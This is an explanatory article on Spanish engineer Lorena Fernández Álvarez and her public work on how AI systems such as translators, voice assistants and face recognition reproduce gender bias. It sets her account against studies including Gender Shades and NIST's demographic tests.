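# Lorena Fernández Álvarez on how AI reproduces gender bias

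## Her work and her explanation of where the bias comes from

Lorena Fernández Álvarez (born 1982) is a Spanish computer engineer who explains to the general public how artificial intelligence (AI) picks up and repeats gender stereotypes. She works at the University of Deusto, a Jesuit university in Bilbao. She focuses on systems most people have encountered, such as automatic translators, voice assistants, face recognition and the software that sorts job applications. Most of these systems learn from examples, such as texts, photographs or past decisions, instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Engineers call these examples training data. If most doctors in the texts are men, a system trained on them will tend to present the next doctor as a man too, even if nobody intended it.

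Most of the evidence in Fernández's talks comes from other people's studies. She adds an explanation of the cause that a radio listener can follow. Her explanation is worth testing because the remedy depends on it. Better training examples should correct the bias if the examples are its source, but not if it comes from elsewhere.

### Posts and appearances

Fernández directs the University of Deusto's digital communication and heads its AI committee. According to Fordham University's *Lorena Fernández Álvarez*, she has a master's degree in information security and further training in AI ethics, and has co-written a book that explains AI to general readers. The committee sets the university's AI strategy and trains staff and students to use AI, according to Deusto's *Artificial Intelligence at Deusto University*. Anyone at the university who uses AI in their work must disclose it.

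Her longest-running outlet is a technology slot on "Hoy por Hoy Bilbao", a Cadena SER radio programme. She has had the slot since 2009, according to RACCEFYN's *Lorena Fernández Álvarez*. She also belongs to Doce Miradas ("Twelve Gazes"), a collective that argues for a fairer balance between women and men and that won a Basque journalism prize in 2018 for its digital work. Her most direct link to research on AI bias is a seat on the European Commission's expert group on Gendered Innovations, which Stanford University leads. Azkuna Zentroa's *Fernández, Lorena (1982- )* describes the group's task as analysing what happens when work on AI leaves gender out.

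Fernández was giving talks on AI bias by 2 November 2019, when she had a 45-minute slot at Maker Faire Bilbao, a festival of home-made technology, according to *All posts by Lorena Fernández*, her page on the University of Deusto's events calendar. She divided the slot between AI bias and Inspira STEAM, a programme that brings women scientists and engineers into schools. In December 2020 she published an article on face recognition in The Conversation, a site where academics write for lay readers, which the university announced in *Lorena Fernández published "Shadow here, shadow there"* (2020). Judging by the events she calls recent, it was in June 2021 that she spoke online to the Medellín campus of the Universidad Nacional de Colombia. That conversation, which Fernández Álvarez, Castañeda Sepúlveda and Cortés Vela published as *El duro camino de las mujeres en la ciencia* ("The hard road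 of women in science"), includes her detailed explanation of AI bias.

In April 2023 the University of Deusto (2023) reported that she had contributed to a handbook of science journalism, on the gender perspective. In the first week of December 2025 she took part in an AI week at the Universidad Alberto Hurtado in Chile. She joined a roundtable on feminism, AI and gender-based violence in universities and gave a lecture, "From Those Biases to These Algorithms", which covered discriminatory software alongside the overlooked women of early computing (University of Deusto, *Deusto participates in Artificial Intelligence Week at the Universidad Alberto Hurtado (Chile)*, 2025). Two months later she appeared before a committee of the Basque Parliament, at the start of a year of policy work.

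Much of this activity concerns a related problem, the shortage of women in engineering. In the first year of the Spanish figures she looked up, women made up 30.12% of computing students, and by 2019 their share had fallen. Fernández Álvarez and colleagues discuss at length the "leaky pipeline" through which girls and women drop out of science. She adds her own term, glass corridors (*pasillos de cristal*), for the pressures that steer children towards certain subjects while they believe they are choosing freely. With Pablo Garaizar and Iñigo Maestro, she designed Nobel Run, a board game about women scientists and the obstacles they met. She thinks the shortage also affects software, because the women missing from engineering classes are later missing from the teams that build systems, which makes those systems worse.

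### Where she locates the cause

Fernández had quoted on Twitter the mathematician Cathy O'Neil's line that algorithms are opinions locked inside mathematics. When the moderator in Medellín raised it, Fernández agreed. She said that mathematics is a model of objectivity unless you are encoding an opinion, and that she knew of no greater fallacy in her field than the claim that technology is neutral.

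Fernández Álvarez uses the example of a bridge, which everyone takes to be neutral, to explain bias to her students. She and her colleagues say that in the 1920s New York built bridges on the way to Long Island's leisure grounds that were high enough for private cars but too low for public transport, to keep away people of the wrong social class. The usual version of the story concerns the low overpasses on Robert Moses's parkways, and historians still argue over whether he meant them to keep buses out. Her claim that the builders programmed an ideology into the bridge depends on that intent. Her argument about software depends only on the weaker claim that the height someone chooses for a bridge determines who can pass, whatever the reason for the choice.

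Unlike a bridge, an AI system learns from examples, and Fernández gives this further cause of bias the most weight. The examples come from people who live in a society with settled ideas about who does what. In one of her cases, a program fails to recognise a man who is cooking because its makers trained it on photographs in which the cooks were mostly women. She sees this as a problem with the training rather than the program's ability. Similarly, when girls lose confidence in science, she places the fault in the society around them rather than in the girls.

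She illustrated how far such habits reach into print with a Spanish study of about 115 secondary-school textbooks. According to Fernández Álvarez and colleagues, women account for about 5% of appearances in the science books and 1% in the technology books. She cited the study as evidence of women's invisibility and did not apply it to AI, but an AI system that learned what an engineer is from those books would have almost no women to learn from. This kind of skew in training data is called *data bias*.

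Fernández Álvarez traces bias to *design choices* as well as data. These choices are what a system's makers tell it to optimise, how they test it and what voice they give it. She told the Medellín audience that the choice of model sometimes produces discrimination too. The University of Deusto's *Deusto shares its expert insight with the Basque Parliament* (2026) records her comparing technology to a photograph, for which someone picks the angle and the light and decides what stays outside the frame. She told the parliamentary committee that AI systems feed on both human data and human decisions.

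Her clearest example of a design choice comes from outside AI. She says an all-male team developed the first crash-test dummy, and none of them considered that a pregnant woman might drive. She concludes that teams without diversity lack some of the life experience that good design requires. The example supports this conclusion less than it seems to, because cost and regulation also affect what a car maker tests, and an all-male team required to test for pregnant drivers would presumably have done so. It does support the narrower claim that people don't run tests they haven't thought of, and that they think first of cases like their own. Whether mixed teams build less biased AI is an empirical question that this anecdote can't settle.

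Biased data and design choices can produce the same skewed output, so it helps to have a way to tell them apart. One way is to retrain the same program on balanced examples. If the skew disappears, the data were responsible. Another is to keep the data and change what the program optimises. The distinction blurs because somebody also chose the data. In the photograph comparison, what is left outside the frame may be a test or half the people. It is convenient to call the skew in the data "data bias", wherever it came from, and to call the decision to train on it without checking a design choice.

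Other writers, whom she does not cite, divide the causes in a similar way. An article in Telos, the magazine of Fundación Telefónica, attributes bias to discriminatory patterns in historical data and to designs that lack suitable criteria for what to optimise, among many other causes. As early as 1996, according to a teaching comic from Data Responsibly, Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum distinguished three kinds of bias in computer systems. Pre-existing bias comes from society and would exist without the computer. Technical bias comes from how people build the system, and emergent bias from how people use it.

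Fernández also discusses how people use AI systems, which a simple division into data and design leaves out. She describes automation bias, the human tendency to favour whatever an automated system suggests. She says people have accepted the idea that an algorithm decides more objectively than a person because it is all ones and zeros. Automation bias need not skew the system itself, but it explains why a skewed result can stand for years without anyone objecting, and why she spends so much time on the bridge before turning to software. She adds that gender seldom acts alone. It combines with race, class, age and other traits, so a system may treat two women very differently. A disadvantage that arises from such a combination is called *intersectional bias*.

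### How a skew in the data can grow

An invented example shows the difference between the two causes. Suppose a system is trained on 100 sentences that reveal a doctor's gender, and the doctor is a man in 90 of them and a woman in 10. That imbalance is the data bias. The system then translates 100 new sentences that leave the doctor's gender open into Spanish, where it must write either *el médico* or *la médica*. If its makers built it always to pick the likeliest form, it will write *el médico* all 100 times, because the masculine is likelier in every sentence, even though a tenth of the doctors in the training sentences were women.

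This is *bias amplification*, in which the output is more skewed than the data the system learned from. The data skewed the output towards men, and the makers' rule increased the skew. If they had built the system to choose at random in the proportions of the training data, the doctor would have been a man about 90 times, which would have repeated society's bias without increasing it.

The first rule is preferred because it scores better. Suppose 90 of the 100 doctors in the new sentences are men. A system that always writes the masculine gets 90 right. A system that chooses at random, writing the masculine 90% of the time, gets 82 right on average, made up of 81 of the 90 men and 1 of the 10 women. Makers who optimise for the number of correct answers will therefore settle on the first rule, even if no one on the team has any opinion about women doctors. Its average of 90% looks respectable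 and hides the fact that it gets every woman wrong.

Better data also help less than one might expect. If 49 of the sentences are about women instead of 10, the masculine form is still the likeliest, so the output is still 100 men. At 51, the output becomes 100 women, which is also wrong. Under this rule, the gap between data and output widens as the data approach balance, from 10 percentage points when 90 of the doctors are men to 49 points when 51 are. A system that displayed both forms would avoid the error even with the old data.

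Real systems are less crude than this one. They take the rest of the sentence into account, so a mention of the doctor's husband may lead them to choose the feminine. Many language models (AI systems trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce text, as in chatbots) choose among several likely words instead of always taking the most likely. But when the context gives little help, these systems still tend to favour the majority.

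Fernández uses "amplify" more loosely. The University of Deusto quotes her in Chile as hoping for AI "not to amplify inequalities", and a widely used system could deepen an inequality even if its output were no more skewed than its data. She had made a related point in Medellín, where she said that AI had long since stopped predicting the future and was now causing it. She worried about a society in which the privileged deal with people, and everyone else with algorithms that fit a single model of a person. The doctor example suggests another way that AI could deepen an inequality. If someone published the system's 100 sentences and trained a later system on these and the original 100, the doctor would be a man in 190 of the 200 training sentences. The skew would have risen from 90% to 95% with no change in the medical profession.

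Fernández Álvarez attributes the bias in her best-known example, the translation program, to its data, because the program learns from translations that people make, and people are biased. By the arithmetic above, that would explain why the program usually makes the doctor a man, but not why it always does.

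## Machine translation and voice assistants

Turkish uses one pronoun, *o*, for both "he" and "she", so anyone translating a Turkish sentence about a doctor into English has to choose a gender that the original leaves open. In *¿Puede la tecnología ser machista?* ("Can technology be sexist?"), Fernández Álvarez (2021) listed how Google Translate handled such sentences. It made the cook and the nurse women, and the engineer and the doctor men. It also translated two sentences that weren't about jobs as "she is lazy" and "he is hardworking". These two are the hardest to excuse because no employment figures could support them, whereas someone could defend the guess about the engineer on the grounds that most engineers are men.

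Fernández explained that the program learns from the translations people make in Google's own tool and from digital publications. Her bibliography lists Gendered Innovations, a project whose expert group she sits on, as a source on translation. It does not list the two best-known experiments on the subject, by Bolukbasi and colleagues and by Prates and colleagues, so they are an independent check on her account.

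### How a translation program fills the gap

Take the English sentence "The doctor called the nurse." English marks the gender of neither person. Spanish has to mark both, which leaves four translations that are equally faithful to the original. Suppose that in the training data nine doctors in ten were men and nine nurses in ten were women, and that the gender of one had no bearing on the gender of the other. The four versions would then have these likelihoods:

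| Spanish version | Doctor | Nurse | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| *El médico llamó a la enfermera* | man | woman | 81% |
| *El médico llamó al enfermero* | man | man | 9% |
| *La médica llamó a la enfermera* | woman | woman | 9% |
| *La médica llamó al enfermero* | woman | man | 1% |

If its makers have set the program to print the most likely version, it prints the first one every time. The figures are invented, and a real program writes a word or part of a word at a time rather than looking up whole sentences in a table. At each step, it calculates how likely every possible continuation is, given the English sentence and the Spanish it has already written. The outcome is much the same. As with the lone doctor in the earlier example, the less likely versions never appear.

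Translation programs skew gender in two ways. They follow the stereotype of the job, which can produce feminine forms, as with the nurse in this example. They also tend to choose the masculine form when the source leaves gender open, which is called the *masculine default*. Spanish grammar encourages this default because a masculine plural can stand for a mixed group: *los médicos* can refer to a hospital staff of forty women and one man. Masculine forms are therefore overrepresented in Spanish text relative to the number of men it describes. Fernández wants people to correct society as well as the algorithms, but this part of the skew would remain in Spanish text even if every profession were half female.

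Other imbalances in the data relate more to who is speaking. *Sesgos invisibles* ("Invisible biases"; Toledo-Báez and García-Serrano, 2025) cites a count in which women spoke only 30% of the sentences in Europarl, a collection of European Parliament proceedings that researchers use to train translation programs. It also cites a 2020 study by Hovy and colleagues in which several commercial translation programs tended to make a text's author seem older and male. This kind of skew affects style, so checking the professions would not reveal it.

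### What word embeddings store

A program that handles language first has to turn words into numbers. A *word embedding* is a list of numbers, often a few hundred, that represents one word. The numbers start out arbitrary, and the program adjusts them as it trains on text until words that people use in similar contexts have similar lists. "Doctor" and "surgeon" therefore end up with similar lists, although nobody has given the program a definition of either word.

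The differences between embeddings are also informative. In a simplified example, each embedding has only two numbers: "man" is (2, 1), "woman" is (−2, 1), "programmer" is (1, 6) and "homemaker" is (−3, 5). To complete the analogy "man is to programmer as woman is to …", the program takes "programmer", subtracts "man" and adds "woman". The result is (−3, 6), and the nearest word is "homemaker".

Those numbers are made up to produce the answer, but Bolukbasi and colleagues got the same answer in 2016 from embeddings learned from Google News, as the Spanish Observatorio Igualdad y Empleo (an observatory on equality and employment) recounts. The result is striking because news reports rarely state that women belong at home. The association built up from thousands of individually harmless sentences.

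The analogy somewhat exaggerates the effect. Programs that solve such puzzles normally exclude the words in the question from the possible answers, so "man is to programmer as woman is to programmer" was never available. It is fair to conclude only that "homemaker" was the nearest of the remaining words. This still supports Fernández's view that ordinary text carries stereotypes into software. It is weaker evidence of how strongly those stereotypes will affect a finished translator's output, which also depends on the rest of the sentence.

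Her own chapter describes associations of this kind in a Google tool that scored online comments for "toxicity" so that websites could filter out abuse. In 2017, Fernández Álvarez reports, a comment containing "I am a man" scored 20%, "I am a woman" 41%, "I am a black woman" 85% and "I am a black lesbian woman" 87%. She attributes this to the examples of abuse that people had collected by hand, most of which contained those terms, so the tool learned to associate the terms with abuse. She presents the scores as an instance of intersectional bias, and they may well be one, but the list lacks "I am a black man". Without that score, it is impossible to tell how much of the jump from 41% to 85% comes from race alone and how much from the combination of race and gender.

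Her clearest example of data bias in language software is CoNLL-2003, a collection of names from online news that developers use to teach programs to recognise people, places and organisations in a text. It contains five times as many men's names as women's, and programs trained on it make more mistakes with women's names. Researchers noticed this only in 2020, after more than 2,500 papers had cited the collection. Adding women's names should help. The case also matters for translation, where a person's name is often the only clue to their gender.

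### Google's two answers

In 2018, Prates and colleagues tested how Google Translate handles gender. They took occupations from a US Bureau of Labor Statistics list and wrote sentences such as "he/she is an engineer" in twelve languages that leave the gender open, including Hungarian, Chinese and Yoruba. They then counted the pronouns in Google's English translations. Masculine pronouns dominated, especially for jobs in science and technology. The program used them more often than men's actual share of those jobs would predict, so it was doing more than reflecting the labour market. It is harder to establish from outside Google whether the program was also amplifying bias in its training data. Mattiazzi (2025), in *AI and Language*, reports that when the same study tested adjectives, "shy" and "kind" mostly produced feminine forms, whereas "arrogant" and "proud" produced masculine pronouns.

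Google responded by showing both a feminine and a masculine version of some translations from English into French, Italian, Portuguese or Spanish, with a note that the translation depends on gender. Fernández Álvarez dates this change to 2020 and attributes it to criticism of the company. *Implicit Sexist Bias in Language and Its Impact on Artificial Intelligence* (Ariño-Bizarro and Ibarretxe-Antuñano, 2024) cites two Google posts on the subject from 2018, so the change began earlier.

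Her chapter describes a closely parallel case involving emojis, though she does not make the comparison. The consortium that standardises emojis originally specified a person at a laptop without giving a gender, and left each company to draw the picture. Most companies drew a man. In 2016 the consortium added separate codes for a woman and a man. The masculine default here came from illustrators, not from a program that had learned from data. Google later adopted the same solution of offering both genders.

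Google's fix was still incomplete when Ariño-Bizarro and Ibarretxe-Antuñano tested the Spanish version in June 2023. Previously, the program had translated the English "friend" as *amigo* if the friend was a judge and *amiga* if the friend was a hairdresser. It now displayed both options, though it wrongly paired the masculine *amigo* with the feminine *enfermera* ("nurse"). From Spanish to English, it still defaulted to one gender. Spanish can leave out the subject of a verb and English can't, so the program had to add "he" or "she" when translating a sentence about someone who prepares dinner. It used "she" for the person who made dinner and spent time on personal care, and "he" for the handy person who liked football.

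Mattiazzi found a similar limit in translation from English to Italian. Google's program gave both feminine and masculine forms for single words, offering *ingegnera* and *ingegnere* for "engineer" and *infermiera* and *infermiere* for "nurse". But it gave only the masculine form for "I spoke with the engineer" and only the feminine for "I spoke with the nurse". Two occupations are a very small sample, and Google may have changed the program since Mattiazzi submitted the article in February 2024. The examples are still a valuable demonstration because anyone can repeat them in a minute.

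Mattiazzi concludes that the technology is not sexist and that the fault lies in the data, much as Fernández does when she discusses translation. But the results also point to Google's design choices. The training data is the same whether "engineer" stands alone or in a sentence, yet Google offers two translations in one case and one in the other. Data bias can explain why the program prefers the masculine form, but not why users see the alternative only where Google has chosen to show it. Google may have good practical reasons for this limit, since a paragraph with five people of unstated gender has 32 possible versions.

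### When people correct the machine

Professional translators increasingly start from a machine's draft and correct it, a task called post-editing. Between December 2022 and April 2023, Toledo-Báez and García-Serrano tested whether translators catch the errors made by DeepL, a widely used translation program. They recruited 36 members of a Spanish translators' association and obtained usable results from 29. The participants worked from English into Spanish on news items from the European Medicines Agency, with instructions to make the text fit to publish. They had no time limit, could use the internet freely, and did not know which drafts came from a machine.

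One item mentioned Emer Cooke, who heads the agency. DeepL called her *presidente*, *director ejecutivo* and *director*. The last two are mistakes, since Spanish has the feminine form *directora*. They go beyond defaulting to the masculine for an unknown person, because the text names her. DeepL may have failed to use her name as a clue because its training data contained few women's names, or few women called Emer, but the experiment did not look into the cause.

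According to the article, 30% of participants left the masculine titles unchanged, but it names only three such people, and three out of 29 is about 10%. The percentages would make sense for a group of ten, perhaps those who received DeepL's draft of that item. The uncertainty matters because the article connects failing to correct the titles with the participants' gender and training. It reports that all the men corrected the titles and that none of those who missed them had formal training in post-editing. In a group of ten with 20% men, "all the men" would be two people. The link with training is plausible, but three cases are too few to establish it.

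All 29 participants kept *expertos*, DeepL's masculine plural for "experts". The authors count this as a failure, since guides to inclusive language recommend *especialistas*, which has the same form for women and men. They suggest that reading the machine's version first makes translators more likely to accept it. That may be so, but the Spanish academy's grammar permits *expertos* for a mixed group, and many participants might have chosen it without seeing DeepL's version. The unanimous result shows how normal the generic masculine is among professionals. The titles are a better test of whether people notice a machine's errors, and most participants noticed the errors in those.

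When an editor misses a wrongly masculine *director* in a translation, the error can affect more than that text. If Google Translate learns partly from published translations, as Fernández says, the next program can learn from the error.

### Why an assistant has a woman's voice

Fernández's chapter does not discuss voice assistants. Her subtitle is "when the 'standard' is masculine", but the standard assistant has long been female, as with Apple's Siri, Amazon's Alexa and Microsoft's Cortana, and in Spain Irene at the rail company Renfe and Eva at the airline Vueling. Ariño-Bizarro and Ibarretxe-Antuñano resolve this apparent contradiction by looking at the work these assistants do. They answer questions, take requests and stay polite, as receptionists do. By contrast, the insurer AXA chose a male virtual agent, Max, for roadside help.

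Somebody has to choose a voice assistant's name and voice, because a program does not acquire them from the data that trains it to recognise speech or answer questions. Companies defend their choices by saying that customers find female voices more pleasant and prefer them for advice, but prefer male voices for technical information. Ariño-Bizarro and Ibarretxe-Antuñano accept that customers have these preferences but argue that a company can decide not to cater to them. In the terms used for translation, the customers' taste reflects society's bias, and building a product around it is a design choice.

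The replies were also a design choice. A writer at Apple wrote Siri's response to a sexist insult, and UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, used it as the title of its 2019 report, *I'd Blush If I Could*. Gómez, in *El sexismo de Siri ruboriza a la Unesco* ("Siri's sexism makes UNESCO blush"), quotes the report's complaint about obliging machines that pass themselves off as women and enter homes, cars and offices. UNESCO considered Siri's meek response to abuse a clear example of gender bias written into a product, and called on companies to stop making the female voice the default.

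Apple had by then replaced the line with a flat statement that Siri did not know how to respond. In 2021 it also stopped giving English-speaking users a female voice by default and asked them to choose one. Neither change required new training data or a change in society, which is strong evidence that the bias came from the makers. Newer assistants use language models to compose their answers, so data now influence what they say, but companies still select the voice.

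Other developers have tried to avoid choosing between a male and a female voice. The Spanish trade union confederation CCOO (2021) described Q, a voice intended to sound neither male nor female, which Copenhagen Pride developed with the organisation Equal AI, several creative agencies and a sound studio. The Spanish bank BBVA asked users in Argentina, Colombia, Spain and Mexico what mattered to them in an assistant, and made gender neutrality one of the defining traits of its own, Blue. But CCOO remarks that people assign a gender to an assistant as soon as they hear it, as if women could not have deep voices or men high ones. Someone who thinks of an assistant as a female secretary may therefore hear a neutral voice as a woman's. Costa, in a University of Lisbon thesis on how Alexa, Cortana, Google Assistant and Siri have changed their stance on gender, considers variety and customisation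 as possible remedies, but finds that current solutions still tend to reinforce traditional ideas.

UNESCO also worries that people who spend the day giving orders to a compliant female voice may come to expect the same compliance from women. The scripts and voices show that the products embody a stereotype, and the customer surveys suggest that many buyers already held it before they bought one. Neither shows whether the assistant strengthens the stereotype. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign people male, female or neutral voices, let them use the assistant for some months, and compare how they then speak to women. Even without such a trial, companies have a reason to change the default, because the change costs them little and users who want the female voice can still select it.

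## Face and image recognition: her article of December 2020

Fernández's article in the Spanish edition of The Conversation was called "Sombra aquí, sombra allá: reconocimiento facial discriminatorio" ("Shadow here, shadow there: discriminatory facial recognition"). The title echoes a line about eye shadow in "Maquillaje", a 1980s pop song by the Spanish band Mecano, and *sombra* can also suggest a shade of skin. According to the University of Deusto's summary, she argued that software can now recognise faces and identify emotions, gender and race, but that the algorithms do not work equally well for everyone.

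That claim covers several technologies, which fail in different ways and for different reasons.

### Detecting, matching and guessing

Face detection determines only whether a picture contains a face and where it is. A computer receives a photograph as a grid of numbers recording brightness and colour. In *Understanding bias in facial recognition technologies*, Leslie describes a method from 2001 that slides rectangular patterns across this grid and checks for changes in brightness typical of faces, such as the edge between the eyes and the forehead. It finds faces quickly but cannot tell one from another.

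In 2009 two workers at a camping shop showed in a YouTube video that a Hewlett-Packard webcam followed the lighter-skinned worker's face but stopped moving when the darker-skinned one took over. The company said its software measured the contrast between the eyes and the upper cheek and nose, and might struggle in poor light. Leslie blames the engineers for choosing a technique that suited light skin and apparently not testing it thoroughly on anyone else. These design choices can explain the failure even if the training photographs were perfectly balanced.

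Matching tests whether two photographs show the same person. The program turns each face into a list of numbers, much as a translation program does with words, and measures how close the lists are. In *Por la cara*, Beltrán Pardo (2024) distinguishes two uses of matching. Authentication compares someone's face only with the records of the person they claim to be, as when a phone unlocks. Identification compares it with everyone in a group, and each added comparison is another chance of a false match. If a program wrongly matches one pair of strangers in 10,000, a stranger who picks up a phone will almost never unlock it, but a search through a million faces will produce about 100 false matches.

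A third task is guessing gender, race or emotion from a face without identifying the person. For emotion, even the correct answer is unclear. Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues concluded in a 2019 review that people scowl only about 30% of the time when they are angry, and also scowl for other reasons. A program could therefore recognise scowls equally well on every face and still be bad at detecting anger.

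Fernández moves between these tasks. In her online talk to the Medellín campus, she told the story of Joy Buolamwini, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who was building a mirror that would overlay images, such as a lion or the tennis player Serena Williams, on the viewer's face. The software failed to detect Buolamwini's face until she put on a white mask. In the conversation that she and colleagues published, Fernández said this happened because Buolamwini was a woman and black. The effect of the mask suggests that skin colour mattered, but it is not evidence about gender. Separating the two required a test on women and men with lighter and darker skin.

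### Gender Shades

Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru carried out such a test in *Gender Shades* (2018), though on guessing gender rather than on detecting faces. They collected portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Finland, Iceland and Sweden. They sorted the faces by the Fitzpatrick scale, a six-step classification of skin types from dermatology, and counted the first three types as lighter and the other three as darker. They then ran the portraits through commercial services from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which sells its service as Face++. The services assigned the wrong gender to these shares of each group:

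| Group | Microsoft | IBM | Face++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.8% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 7.1% | 6.0% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 12.0% | 0.7% |
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.7% | 34.5% |

Microsoft's service classified 93.7% of the 1,270 portraits correctly, but 70% of its errors were on darker-skinned women, who made up a fifth of the people shown. It misclassified roughly 56 of the approximately 271 darker-skinned women, about 19 of the 318 darker-skinned men, about 5 of the 296 lighter-skinned women and none of the 385 lighter-skinned men.

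The average would have looked even better on a typical test of the time. In IJB-A, a US government collection of faces that Buolamwini and Gebru examined, only 4.4% of the people were darker-skinned women. A test with roughly the same proportions might have 1,000 faces, made up of 40 darker-skinned women, 160 darker-skinned men, 200 lighter-skinned women and 600 lighter-skinned men. At the error rates in the table, Microsoft's service would make about 21 mistakes on it, so its accuracy would rise to 98% without any improvement in the software. The *error rate by group*, the percentage of one group's faces that a system gets wrong, does not change with the mix in this way.

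Unlike Fernández's example of the toxicity scores, which had no figure for "I am a black man", the table covers all four groups, so it shows how gender and skin colour combine. Microsoft's error rate was 1.7 points higher for lighter-skinned women, and 6 points higher for darker-skinned men, than for lighter-skinned men. If the two disadvantages simply added up, the rate for darker-skinned women would be 7.7%, but it was 20.8%. Face++ shows intersectional bias even more clearly. It did as well on darker-skinned men as on lighter-skinned ones, so a company that tested it only on men would have concluded that skin colour made no difference.

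Most of the darker-skinned politicians came from African countries and most of the lighter-skinned ones from Nordic countries, whose parliaments may use different cameras and lighting, and this could have affected the results. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore looked at the South African portraits separately and found the same pattern. A more serious limit is that the services used only two gender labels, so the study could not measure how they treat people who fit neither. The study also did not test face matching, although people often cite it as a study of face recognition.

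### The cook and the drill

Software can also guess gender from a person's surroundings. Fernández's example of a program that fails to recognise a man as a cook closely resembles an experiment in *Men Also Like Shopping* (2017), by Jieyu Zhao and colleagues. They used photographs that people had labelled with the activity, who was doing it and with what. Women were the cooks in 67% of the cooking photographs. A program trained on these labelled the cook as a woman 84% of the time in new photographs. In one case, it mislabelled a man at a stove as a woman.

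This is bias amplification, and it can arise even when a program has plenty of visual evidence. Suppose that 50 of 100 cooking photographs show the person clearly, and the program labels all of those correctly. In the other 50 the person has turned away or is out of focus, so the program relies on the kitchen and always chooses "woman". It will label about 84 cooks as women, 34 from the clear photographs and 50 from the unclear ones. The even split is invented, and the real program's errors may not have followed this pattern, but the example reproduces the real result even though the program recognises every man in the clear photographs.

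Fernández first told the Medellín audience that most of the photographs showed women, and later that the training had used only photographs of women. The second version makes the problem sound easier to fix than it is. A third of the cooks in the photographs that Zhao and colleagues used were men, and the program still exaggerated the imbalance.

They reduced the exaggeration without changing the photographs. They had the program choose labels for the whole set together, rather than the most likely label for each picture separately, and required the proportion of women and men in each activity to stay close to that in the training data. This removed about 40% of the exaggeration, with almost no loss of accuracy. The original two-to-one imbalance remained because the method was designed to match it. Fernández's explanation accounts for the imbalance in the data, but the program's exaggeration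 of it depended at least partly on how its makers had it choose labels.

She also described an experiment by Bikolabs, a laboratory in Navarre, which took photographs of women holding a drill and used FaceApp, a phone app that alters faces, to make the women look like men. According to Fernández Álvarez and colleagues, an image-recognition program detected the drill when the face looked male, but a cleaning cloth when it looked female. Zhao and colleagues had shown the reverse effect, in which the setting changed how a program identified the person.

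The design is good because it is a simple *audit experiment*, a test that gives a system cases identical except for one trait and compares the results. But the test is less reliable if the two pictures differ in other ways, and FaceApp may alter skin texture or lighting along with gender. Fernández did not say how many photographs produced the effect, so the test is better evidence that such an error can happen than of how often it does.

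### When the software picks out the wrong person

A wrong guess about gender is usually an insult or a nuisance, but a wrong match can lead the police to an innocent person. In December 2019, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the largest study of how such errors vary by sex and ethnicity. Patrick Grother, Mei Ngan and Kayee Hanaoka tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on more than 18 million photographs, including those from police mugshots, visa applications and border crossings.

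They counted two kinds of error. In a false negative, the program fails to match two photographs of the same person, who may then have to try again at a passport gate. In a false positive, it matches photographs of two different people. False positives varied far more between demographic groups than false negatives did. In one-to-one comparisons, many algorithms produced them 10 to 100 times as often for Asian and African American faces as for white ones. Women had more false positives than men across algorithms and sets of photographs, though this gap was smaller than the gap between ethnic groups. In searches through a database of mugshots, African American women had the highest false positive rates, which matches the pattern in *Gender Shades*, although that study tested a different task.

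NIST's results offer some support for Fernández's view that the cause lies in the data. Several algorithms from China did not show the usual excess of false positives for East Asian faces. NIST suggested that their developers might have trained them on more East Asian faces, but it could not inspect the training data.

The gap between women and men is harder to explain by a shortage of women in the training photographs. Vítor Albiero, Kai Zhang and Kevin Bowyer tested that explanation in 2020 by training face-matching programs on sets of photographs with seven different proportions of women and men. An even split did not close the gap, which was smallest when the training set contained more men than women. Researchers have proposed other causes, including makeup, hairstyles that cover part of the face and differences in face shape. Adding photographs of women is still sensible where there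 are few, but it may not be enough to close the gap.

Fernández's example of trans people also shows a problem that more photographs alone might not solve. She said that face recognition failed for them because hormones changed their faces during transition, and that the result depended on which parts of the face the model used. A developer could collect thousands more portraits of trans people and still have this problem if each person appeared only once, because the program would not learn which features stay the same through a transition.

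### How much of the gap has closed

Companies improved their products quickly after *Gender Shades*, as Fernández told her audience. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test for *Actionable Auditing* (2019). The error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen from 20.8% to 1.5% at Microsoft, from 34.5% to 4.1% at Face++, and by half, to 17%, at IBM. Amazon, which the first study had not tested, misclassified 31% of darker-skinned women. The teaching slides *Equidad, Rendición de Cuentas, y Transparencia en el Aprendizaje Automático* also list them as the group on which its Rekognition service did worst. Microsoft said it had broadened its training data and improved the program, so its lower error rate does not show how much each change contributed.

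Defenders of face recognition can fairly object that the well-known error rates describe old products. NIST's 2019 report partly supports this objection, since it found that some of the most accurate identification algorithms had no detectable difference in false positives between groups. NIST still tests new algorithms and now publishes their false-match rates by sex, age and region of birth. These rates still differ widely between developers. A large gap between groups is therefore avoidable, but a police force may not have bought the algorithm that performs best in laboratory tests.

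In December 2025, the British government published tests by the National Physical Laboratory of the software that police used to search a national database of photographs. At one setting, searches for people who were not in the database produced false matches for 0.04% of white people, 4% of Asian people and 5.5% of black people. Among black people, the rate was 0.4% for men and 9.9% for women. The government said it had bought a replacement with no statistically significant bias. That supports the claim that better software exists, but the police had still been using the older program.

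### Whether equal accuracy would be enough

Fernández mentioned IBM's withdrawal from face recognition just after describing how the software had improved, as though both addressed the same problem. IDB's *Tres puntos sobre sesgos en la tecnología* groups IBM with Amazon and Microsoft, which also pulled back in 2020. But in its public letter, IBM objected to the use of the technology for mass surveillance and racial profiling, which better accuracy does not prevent.

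Critics have since taken this objection further. Library Freedom's *Tres datos sobre reconocimiento facial* (2026) criticises racial, gender and age bias in the algorithms, but calls face recognition dangerous however well it works. *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push* (Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed, 2026) describes how US immigration agents in Minnesota used a phone app, Mobile Fortify, to scan people's faces and search for them in several government databases. Even if the software is equally accurate for everyone, a neighbourhood where agents scan people ten times as often as in another of the same size will have about ten times as many false matches.

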